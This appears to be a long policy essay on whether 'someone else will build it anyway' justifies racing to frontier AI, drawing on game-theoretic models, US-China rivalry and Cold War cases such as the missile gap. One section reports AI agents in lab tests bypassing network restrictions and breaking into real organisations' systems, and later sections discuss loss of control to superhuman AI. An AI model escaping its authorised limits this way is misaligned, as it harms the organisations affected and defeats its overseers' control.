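Both trends can continue at once. Each year, more firms will be able to build a model as good as today's best, while fewer may be able to afford to build that year's best. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to break into ordinary company networks, the first trend matters more, and any delay gained by holding back will end as costs fall and more firms reach that level. If the danger comes from having much more capable AI than anyone else, the second trend matters more, and the actors who would have to agree to hold back may remain three or four firms under one government, plus China.

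Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore expects governments to recognise the point of no return only after passing it, and recommends that they start tracking chips now, while the chips are still in only a few places.

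## What happens when one AI developer or state holds back

The heads of several leading AI companies now say that AI is advancing too fast. Their reason for not slowing down alone is mostly that someone else would build it anyway.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the conditions under which it develops and releases models. An earlier version pledged to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A lab far ahead could still pause under a policy like this, but recent leads have usually been short, so few labs would have met the condition.

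In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That combines premise 1 (someone else will build it) with premise 3 (the result will be no better in their hands). But he also called building too fast reckless and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. So he thinks the time gained by slowing down could be useful.

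His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone, but that step doesn't require it to slow down. The second and third steps would, and they depend on other companies and governments.

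Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised the same access for evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Still, their responses were a change from the fatalism of Altman's 2015 email.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept the companies' claim that each can slow itself but not the others, and that one that paused alone could lose years of work "while the world is no safer". They think investors make this worse. By one estimate they cite, Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and much of that money is committed for years ahead.

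Dave Karpf is more suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one, and was preparing to go public. An agreed slowdown might well suit the company in front, which is a reason not to let Anthropic set the limits, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

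Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how they build it. This is a better defence of joining the race than the claim that someone will build AI anyway. It is strongest if careful developers influence the others, through example or law, because one company's safeguards don't make a rival's model safer.

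### The pauses of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

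OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past its network controls, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

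OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI itself began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its large training run.

These episodes are too short to show that a pause achieves nothing. Developers work on a model for months before they release it, so Anthropic and Google must have started theirs before OpenAI's pauses. If a pause did lead rivals to speed up or relax, the effect would appear in models released much later. The pauses were also partial, and both companies were trying to fix their own security problems rather than slow the industry. Nobody can observe what they would have released without the pauses. The episodes do show that a commercial lab can stop important work for weeks and remain among the leaders.

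### Three labs in a race

A formal model can at least make the reasoning behind the labs' claims explicit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a final stretch of development, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

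At a research share of 50%, the stretch takes 18 months. Slower research delays the end by less than one might expect, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do with it. Gan also assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. With a research share of x, the number of months T follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving the share to 25% therefore lengthens the stretch only from 18 months to about 22.

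Delay makes the labs safer because safety researchers keep learning. A year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also exposes people to each dangerous model for more months, but with Gan's numbers the learning usually outweighs the added exposure.

#### Why they go faster than they would like

A lab that finished one month earlier would gain about 2.75%. About 0.25% would come from receiving its profits sooner, and about 2.5% from being more likely to win the main commercial prize, which tends to go to whoever is ahead. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

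The lab weighs this against the extra danger. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' prospects, but each lab counts only its own loss. It keeps speeding up until finishing a month earlier would add 2.75 percentage points to the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period. When all three labs reason this way, every month they save together adds about 8.3 points.

A rule that sets the same research share for every lab removes most of the temptation. One of the three labs will win the prize at any speed, so together they gain only the 0.25% from finishing a month earlier. They would therefore slow down until another month of delay reduced the hazard by less than 0.25 points.

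| Arrangement | Share spent on capability research | Length of the final stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
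| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan also chose how strongly the prize depends on speed so that three racing labs would pick the 50% share. The 69 months is a result of the model. By the end of that time, even a 0.06% share would be more computing power than the labs had in total at the start, because computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold.

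The model also implies, oddly, that open-source AI could slow development. If every lab immediately published its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real releases come with a lag and leave out some private research, and foreign rivals read them too.

#### One lab holding back alone

To test lone restraint, Gan fixes one lab's research share at a low level and lets the other two respond.

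| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if the same share binds all three | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan stresses that one lab holding back achieves much less than a common rule. That is right, but the first row is also a problem for the inevitability argument. According to the formula above, rivals with a 35% share finish in about 20 months. The restrained lab has delayed the technology by only two months, so premise 2, that a rival will build it about as soon, is nearly true, yet the chance of catastrophe has fallen from 75% to 57%.

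Most of that fall would have happened even if the rivals had stayed at 50%. The chance would still have dropped to about 61%, because there would have been two reckless projects instead of three. In the model, each project can cause a catastrophe by itself, so removing one helps even when the others finish on time. The claim that one lab's pause leaves the world no safer would hold if the danger came only from the first lab to finish, or if the pausing lab's own project added little to the danger. The claim seems doubtful for the loss of control that Amodei fears.

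Rivals could also respond in the opposite way. Gan finds that, near the starting point, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value and speed up if it is small. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so even the direction of a rival's response to a small act of restraint depends on the prize's relative size, which nobody knows.

#### How much depends on the inputs

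Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The value given to safety research is based on another figure from that example, a judgement that government limits on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%.

If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, because labs would want to go faster than 50% even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those researchers were not asked about a takeoff this fast.

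The length of the race matters less. The common rule extends a race that would take 36 months at full speed to 84 months, and one that would take nine months to 63. But if the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, the model again fails to produce a race at the assumed 50% share.

The result depends most on the assumption that safety researchers learn something during a delay. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and labs wouldn't do it whether they were racing or under a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the final stretch does. The labs in the model ignore both their customers' benefits and the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone else, so the pace they prefer is not necessarily the best one for the public.

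### Would China take the lead?

If the American government slowed all its own labs, it would still face competition from China. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. "We're leading China in AI," he said, adding that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

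The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had made the same objection in October 2025. It was responding to a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. The think tank said an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

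Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the reasoning behind such claims. Each of two states gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the rival does, a state scores more by racing, so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3.

Critics reply that racing also makes catastrophe more likely for the winner, so the points assigned to each outcome may be wrong. They also doubt that the first state to build human-level AI could dominate the rest. Their objection to treating the rival as certain to race matters most here, because a state can influence whether its rival races, and one of the main ways it does so is by racing itself.

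#### What China appears to be doing

Rendall and colleagues examine whether China is racing to superintelligence and see little of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation.

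They also find the American position inconsistent. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, but the government later loosened its controls on selling AI chips to China. They worry most that talk of a race could start one, because China may feel compelled to join if it believes the Americans are racing.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about a government's intentions. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty against biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake, so Beijing's limits on imports of American chips are better evidence that it is not in a hurry to build advanced AI.

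Beijing's intentions are disputed, but part of the American objection still holds because Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep developing AI whatever their government wants. The argument by Rendall and colleagues is therefore less relevant to whether China would catch up than to how fast it would go and what it would do next.

How much advantage a lead gives also matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would outweigh factories, energy and alliances. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, it is not obvious that the American government would still control it.

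### When a pause would serve each state

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. The model drops the prisoner's dilemma's assumption that losing to a rival is the worst that can happen. A state that wins safely scores 1. If the winner takes everything, the loser scores 0, and if either state loses control of superintelligence, both score −C. Racing makes a state faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A pausing state can still win, and does so safely.

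What the states do depends on C, which measures how bad they think a loss of control would be. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

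In the middle range, a moratorium is stable once it exists because neither state gains by breaking it. Starting one is harder, because each state has to believe that the other will really pause. A smaller gap between the winner's and loser's benefits also helps. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the lower threshold falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races, because the state behind sees a chance to overtake. American officials fear this situation.

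A government that thought losing control would mean human extinction would presumably put C well above 1.6, and perhaps above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving toward that view. They cite warnings from leading researchers, polls in which most Americans want superintelligence delayed until it is safe, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. Most of this evidence is Western and reveals little about how Chinese leaders see the risk. It also did not persuade Trump, who said in September 2026 that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

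The model leaves out the practical problem of checking that a rival has paused. It also treats each state as a single actor making one decision, when a real race would involve many decisions, elections and companies with their own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it is not quite independent of the other work against racing, because Leonard Dung co-wrote all three papers on that side. Two of his co-authors on this paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement in favour of a moratorium.

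If a government fears losing control more than it fears losing the race, then "they will do it anyway" is not a sufficient reason to race, whatever the exact numbers. The government would also have to believe that its own racing reduced the danger.

### The Accord and the dialogue as possible common rules

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August 2026 to end confusion over how it would regulate frontier AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results.

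The Accord covers most of the leading American developers, which no company could have achieved alone. But it is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention the speed of development, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. The Accord could still reduce the danger by getting labs to spend more on safety. If every lab in the model spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would cancel part of the gain by putting all their remaining computing power into capabilities. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

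Going from the Accord to a speed limit would take more than the companies' agreement. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. A limit would also need good monitoring, because a lab that secretly broke it while everyone else obeyed would gain the head start that the rule was meant to remove.

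No Chinese company signed the Accord. The American and Chinese governments had planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, before Trump met Xi Jinping. After the summit the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The dialogue and the channel don't limit what anyone may build, but they could help in the middle range of the moratorium model, where two states would both prefer to pause and neither trusts the other to do it.

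That trust is scarce. In his essay, Amodei called for a slower pace, but also for tighter controls on chips for China and action against Chinese labs that train on American models' answers. The state-backed Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American dominance, The Standard reported. The Soviets made much the same objection to the American plan for atomic energy in 1946, and both proposals would have left the United States ahead. Amodei thinks the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues counter with a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

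Some useful steps need no agreement. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so Rendall and colleagues recommend that whoever learns how to make AI safer share the method. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike a pause, sharing safety methods is most useful when the rival will build the technology anyway.

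## What separates the cases, and where they fail as guides to AI

In these cases, the wait for a second builder ranged from a few months to more than half a century, so a second builder does not always come soon after the first. The table gives brief answers to the five case questions.

| Case | Who could build it | Who was trying | Follower gap | Effect of the first builder on rivals | Why others stopped or stayed out |
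|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States; Soviet Union after the war | One programme at full scale | 4 years | Turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme | Germany thought it would come too late |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States and Soviet Union at first | Both | 3 years | Little on the Soviet Union, more on Britain | Nobody stopped |
| Biological weapons | Most industrial states | Soviet Union throughout, United States until 1969 | Does not apply | Gave the Soviets ideas | United States saw little military use |
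| Later nuclear weapons | About two dozen states by 1977 | 17 committed projects in all | Does not apply | Threatened some states, protected others | Allies, pressure, little need, failure |
| Nerve agents | Germany; others lacked only the discovery | Germany | 3 years to possession, 10 to 16 to mass production | Supplied the weapon, through capture | Did not know it existed |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | United States alone for about 20 years | 34 years | Showed that it worked | Cost, skill, other priorities |
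| Crewed Moon landing | United States, perhaps Soviet Union | Both until 1974 | 57 years so far | Drew the Soviets in, then took the prize | Second place was worth little |
| Nuclear-powered missile | United States, perhaps Soviet Union | United States until 1964 | 61 years from engine test to claimed Russian flight | No copy during the Cold War | Ballistic missiles did the job |
| EUV lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon as far as a prototype | ASML, later China | 7 years so far | Sold to most potential rivals | Cost, few customers |
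| Frontier AI | About nine firms in two countries | All nine | 3 months to match GPT-5, 8 for a Chinese firm | Helped followers, by an unknown amount | Nobody has stopped for long |

### Why some rivals followed quickly

The Soviet Union quickly followed the United States in building both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and AI firms have followed one another even faster. In each case, a determined rival was already at work. Soviet physicists were studying both weapons before the first American tests, and AI firms often have their next model in training when a competitor releases a better one. The rivals also wanted something they could get in no other way. Stalin could counter the American atomic bomb only with one of his own. The hydrogen bomb fits this pattern less clearly, since Oppenheimer's committee thought atomic bombs would deter an attack about as well, but the Soviet leaders evidently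 wanted it anyway.

Proof of feasibility and leaked knowledge helped rivals, but they weren't enough. Everyone knew that Americans had walked on the Moon and that the F-117 had bombed Baghdad, and a Moscow publisher had printed part of the theory behind stealth, but rivals still took decades. Stolen knowledge wasn't always necessary either, because the Soviets seem to have developed the two-stage hydrogen bomb largely by themselves. Leaks mattered most to a rival that already wanted the technology. Spying probably saved the Soviets two or three years on an atomic bomb they would have built anyway.

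The long gaps have several causes. Britain and the United States did not know that nerve agents as deadly as Germany's existed. China and Russia lacked the skill and money for stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union had ballistic missiles, so it did not need a nuclear-powered missile, and it had little to gain from landing on the Moon second. Japan and West Germany had American nuclear protection, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea could buy EUV machines instead of developing them.

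This last cause may also affect AI. Most governments can buy access to American models or download Chinese ones, which may help explain why all nine frontier firms are in two countries. If the leading firms stopped selling and publishing their models, some of those governments might start their own programmes.

Wanting a technology badly did not guarantee success. All four launches of the Soviet Moon rocket failed, and most of the nuclear weapons projects that states began after 1970 had not produced a bomb by 2013. China has worked hard on EUV for years but has not yet shown that its prototype can make a chip.

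These ten cases can only show what is possible, not how often a second builder comes soon. They are well documented and had different outcomes, which makes them useful examples but a poor sample. They also aren't independent, since the United States or the Soviet Union was involved in nearly all of them.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that the first builder nearly always went ahead. The United States held back from biological weapons and the nuclear-powered missile, but its officials saw little use for either. No leader in these cases gave up a weapon it thought decisive while a capable rival was still working on it. Many people have that choice in mind when they say someone else will build advanced AI.

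### How well governments judged their rivals

A government deciding whether to hold back has to guess what its rivals are doing. Governments in these cases guessed badly, sometimes overestimating their rivals and sometimes underestimating them. The Allies overestimated the German atomic bomb project and underestimated German nerve agents. Kennedy thought he was in a race to the Moon before the Soviets had decided to compete, and Western intelligence failed for years to recognize the size of the Soviet biological programme. Truman's advisers were right that the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb, though they were inferring it.

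The best-documented mistake was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate.

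Khrushchev encouraged this fear by claiming in February 1959 that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact, according to a history by two agency analysts reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode.

A panel of experts had expected the Soviets to test 20 to 30 more missiles between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August they had tested only 15. The panel decided the Soviets were not running a crash programme after all, though it still thought they might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

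In February 1960 the agencies approved a forecast of how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers. Years later, analysts worked out the true numbers.

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961, even the low end of the main forecast was 35 times too high.

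#### How the error lasted

By the spring of 1960, analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could not confirm a single operational missile outside the test ranges. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile specialist, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and he could find no sign of them. But American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the missiles might have been there. To disprove the missile gap, the analysts needed pictures of almost everywhere the Soviets could have put missiles.

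They also disagreed about what to estimate. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told a congressional committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a Senate hearing the following week, demanded to know why the analysts had changed their method. The new method was better, because a state that could build something may not be trying to. But the analysts knew so little about Soviet intentions that their new forecast was still far too high.

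Rivalry among the American military services made the overestimates worse. In August 1960, the Air Force, which would operate most of the American ICBMs, predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200, and the CIA director chose 400. Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the service with the most to gain from a large threat. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they had an interest in a low number, so their better forecast may not reflect better judgement.

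New sources settled the question. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. An official September 1961 memorandum, published by the State Department, said that the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high. Later that month *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate by the intelligence agencies that the State Department reprinted, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

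The published text of the 1961 estimate gives a wider range of Soviet missile numbers than the exact count of four that people often attribute to it, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does, quoting Daniel Ellsberg. Four was still the right number. By October 1963 the agencies were confident that the Soviets had put their first ICBM on only four launchers at one site, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

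The Soviets could have built more ICBMs than they did. Their first ICBM needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy very few and work on a smaller successor. But the Soviets kept testing the first missile, and the analysts had earlier assumed that they would deploy what they tested.

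#### The American build-up

Alarmed by Sputnik, the American government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By the autumn of 1961 the United States had about forty ICBMs, ten times the Soviet number, and by 1967 it had 1,054.

The Bulletin's claim that this sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs seems too strong, because the Soviets tested one first and the Americans had been working on their own since the mid-1950s. The fear more plausibly affected how many missiles the United States built and how soon. But it can't explain the whole build-up, most of which came after the agencies had corrected their estimate. The Manhattan Project likewise continued after its scientists' original reason for it had disappeared.

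Those who predicted that the Soviets would build a large missile force were right, but they expected it too early. In mid-1963 the Soviets still had fewer launchers than the agencies had expected two years earlier, and that October American analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the American total.

#### The opposite mistake

American intelligence had made the reverse error over the atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one that August. Three weeks later, on 20 September, CIA analysts who had not yet heard about the test repeated the same dates.

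A government can't correct for past mistakes by discounting every warning, because that would have helped in 1960 but done harm in 1949. Belief in the missile gap ended when the Americans, after years of trying, found a way to see what missiles the Soviets had.

Anyone can test a rival's released AI models, so governments can judge them much better than they could judge Soviet missiles. Unreleased models are harder to judge. The Bulletin cites AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that a country can easily fake an advance in AI, and that others may then spend heavily to match something that doesn't exist. Governments also struggle to see what a rival is working on. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear power station is recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

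### Is the nuclear record a fair comparison?

Many of these cases involve nuclear weapons, and critics doubt that we can learn much about AI from them. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and collected the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium and changes faster. Companies do much of the work on AI, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

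Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons because researchers seldom use the comparison to copy a policy directly. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others study failures, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, or use that plan to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before. These uses don't require AI to be much like a nuclear weapon. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI can also be useful.

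That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't justify using the dates as forecasts. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, and we can infer almost nothing from that about how long China would take to match an American AI model.

The choice of comparison can also settle the answer in advance. *No True Scotland* uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for debates over whether AI is like electricity, social media or nuclear weapons. People will expect AI to spread everywhere if they pick electricity, but to have only a handful of owners if they pick nuclear weapons. A more informative question is which features made restraint easier or harder in the past, and whether AI has them.

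### The features that helped past restraint

Maas, in Verfassungsblog, judged AI to be weak in the three features that had helped actors hold back on their own: a long project with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. But he wrote this in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Two of the three now look even weaker, because AI firms sell each new model and about nine firms in two countries can build at the frontier. The third, public aversion, has probably grown stronger. Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful AI development. It is unclear how much that will matter, since people can want slower development and still use the products.

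Disapproval among scientists can hold back a field if it comes early. AI Impacts found that climate scientists long treated research into cooling the planet as taboo. After the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI is well past that early stage, since it already has a large body of research and many people have built careers on it.

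AI has its own history of delay, though. Maas suggests that early investment in an approach based on explicit symbols and rules may have held back neural networks by decades. (Nearly all of today's frontier models are neural networks.) In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Neither delay came from fear of AI. The delays show that AI progress once depended on a few funding decisions, which is much less true now that so many firms and investors are paying for it.

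Maas also thinks AI lacks many of the features that have helped states to ban weapons together. He doesn't conclude that restraint is hopeless, and suggests that law could redirect investment in hardware or change what officials believe about the technology. In one of his examples, people in England went centuries without building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

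### Revenue at every step

The atomic bomb earned nothing during its development, and Apollo took eight years to reach its first landing. A government could have ended either project by refusing the next year's funding. An AI developer can sell this year's model to help pay for the next, and investors are betting on far larger gains. Aguirre describes the potential gain as a significant share of the roughly $100 trillion in annual world output, which companies hope to capture by replacing human labour.

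This strengthens the inevitability argument. A firm that stops leaves paying customers to its rivals, and the rivals don't need to believe in superintelligence to want those customers.

Governments can also slow development that depends on revenue by restricting what firms sell. AI Impacts reports that safety regulation made nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build in the United States, and that building fewer of them slowed the technology's improvement. AI Impacts is unsure whether the same would happen with AI, since developers might be able to make dangerous systems without selling many of them.

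### Copies, costs and the missing test

A spy who steals the whole design of an atomic bomb still needs uranium or plutonium for each bomb, but a thief who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. According to Hatz's summary, Toby Ord argues from the Manhattan Project that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not stop key ideas from leaking, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

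Copying makes it more likely that many actors will have a capability once anyone has built it. But it weakens the claim that one actor's decision makes no difference, because a rival that steals or downloads a model has it because somebody else built it. A leader that expects rivals to steal its work can't also assume their progress would have happened anyway.

Falling costs are better evidence for the inevitability argument. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year, so the number of capable actors grows unless someone stops it. Bomb material has also become cheaper and easier to make, but slowly enough that only nine states have nuclear weapons. A few AI firms that hold back can delay the next level of capability, but they probably can't keep others from ever reaching it.

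AI also has no threshold like the first atomic explosion. A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have given both sides in the Cold War a clear line. AI improves by degrees, and nobody agrees on where development should stop. This makes a common rule harder to write, which strengthens the argument that nobody can stop the race.

If nobody can say where the AI race ends, it is also harder to show that the first to finish will gain a lasting advantage, which is one of the firms' reasons for racing. Kennedy could define victory as a man on the Moon, but a firm that leads on today's AI benchmarks may lose its place within weeks.

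### Private firms

Governments ran the bomb programmes, while companies are building frontier AI. This strengthens the inevitability argument for a single company, which can't sign a treaty or order its rivals to stop, and may break competition law if it agrees with them to slow down.

The American government can't fairly claim to be as powerless as one of its companies. It can pass laws that bind every firm in the country, including most of the leading AI firms, though it would still have to consider China.

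The difference from the past is also smaller than it looks. One company, IG Farben, discovered nerve agents, and another, ASML, makes every commercial EUV machine. In both cases a government stepped in once it saw the military value. German law required IG Farben to report its discovery to the army, and the Dutch government decides which of ASML's machines may go to China.

### AI that speeds up AI research

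Unlike atomic bombs, AI systems already help to develop their successors. Aguirre expects progress to run away once they are as good at this work as human researchers, and he adds that this has arguably begun.

A small lead could then matter much more. Suppose AI quadruples the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there seven months before its rival. (Both numbers are invented.) By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader has made progress that would have taken 28 months at the old speed. The rival is still seven months behind, but the gap between their capabilities is four times as large as it was.

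This strengthens the case for going first, but it doesn't make premise 2, that a rival would build it about as soon, any more likely to be true. If the leader holds back, the rival still arrives seven months later, but the leader loses more by letting it arrive first. A government worried about domination therefore has more reason to race, as it would with any technology that gives a long lead. But if it worries about accidents, it has more reason to want both sides to stop short of that level, because people would have less time to notice a mistake afterwards.

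Nobody knows how large the effect will be. Researchers need ideas, but they also need chips for their experiments, so they may end up waiting for chips if AI supplies more ideas.

### A failure that harms its builder

A government that builds a bomb can usually expect to control it. The main danger is that somebody will use it deliberately, so it makes sense to care who has it. Aguirre argues that superhuman AI would take power from its builders instead of giving them more. If he is right, the country that wins the race could lose control along with everyone else.

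This weakens premise 3, that the result would be no better in a rival's hands and might be worse. "Better us than them" is a good reason to build something that "we" can control, but a poor one if the danger is about the same whoever builds it. There are partial precedents. The United States gave up biological weapons, which its officials thought unpredictable, and the nuclear-powered missile, which would have spread radiation over allied countries. The low military value of both probably mattered more than these dangers.

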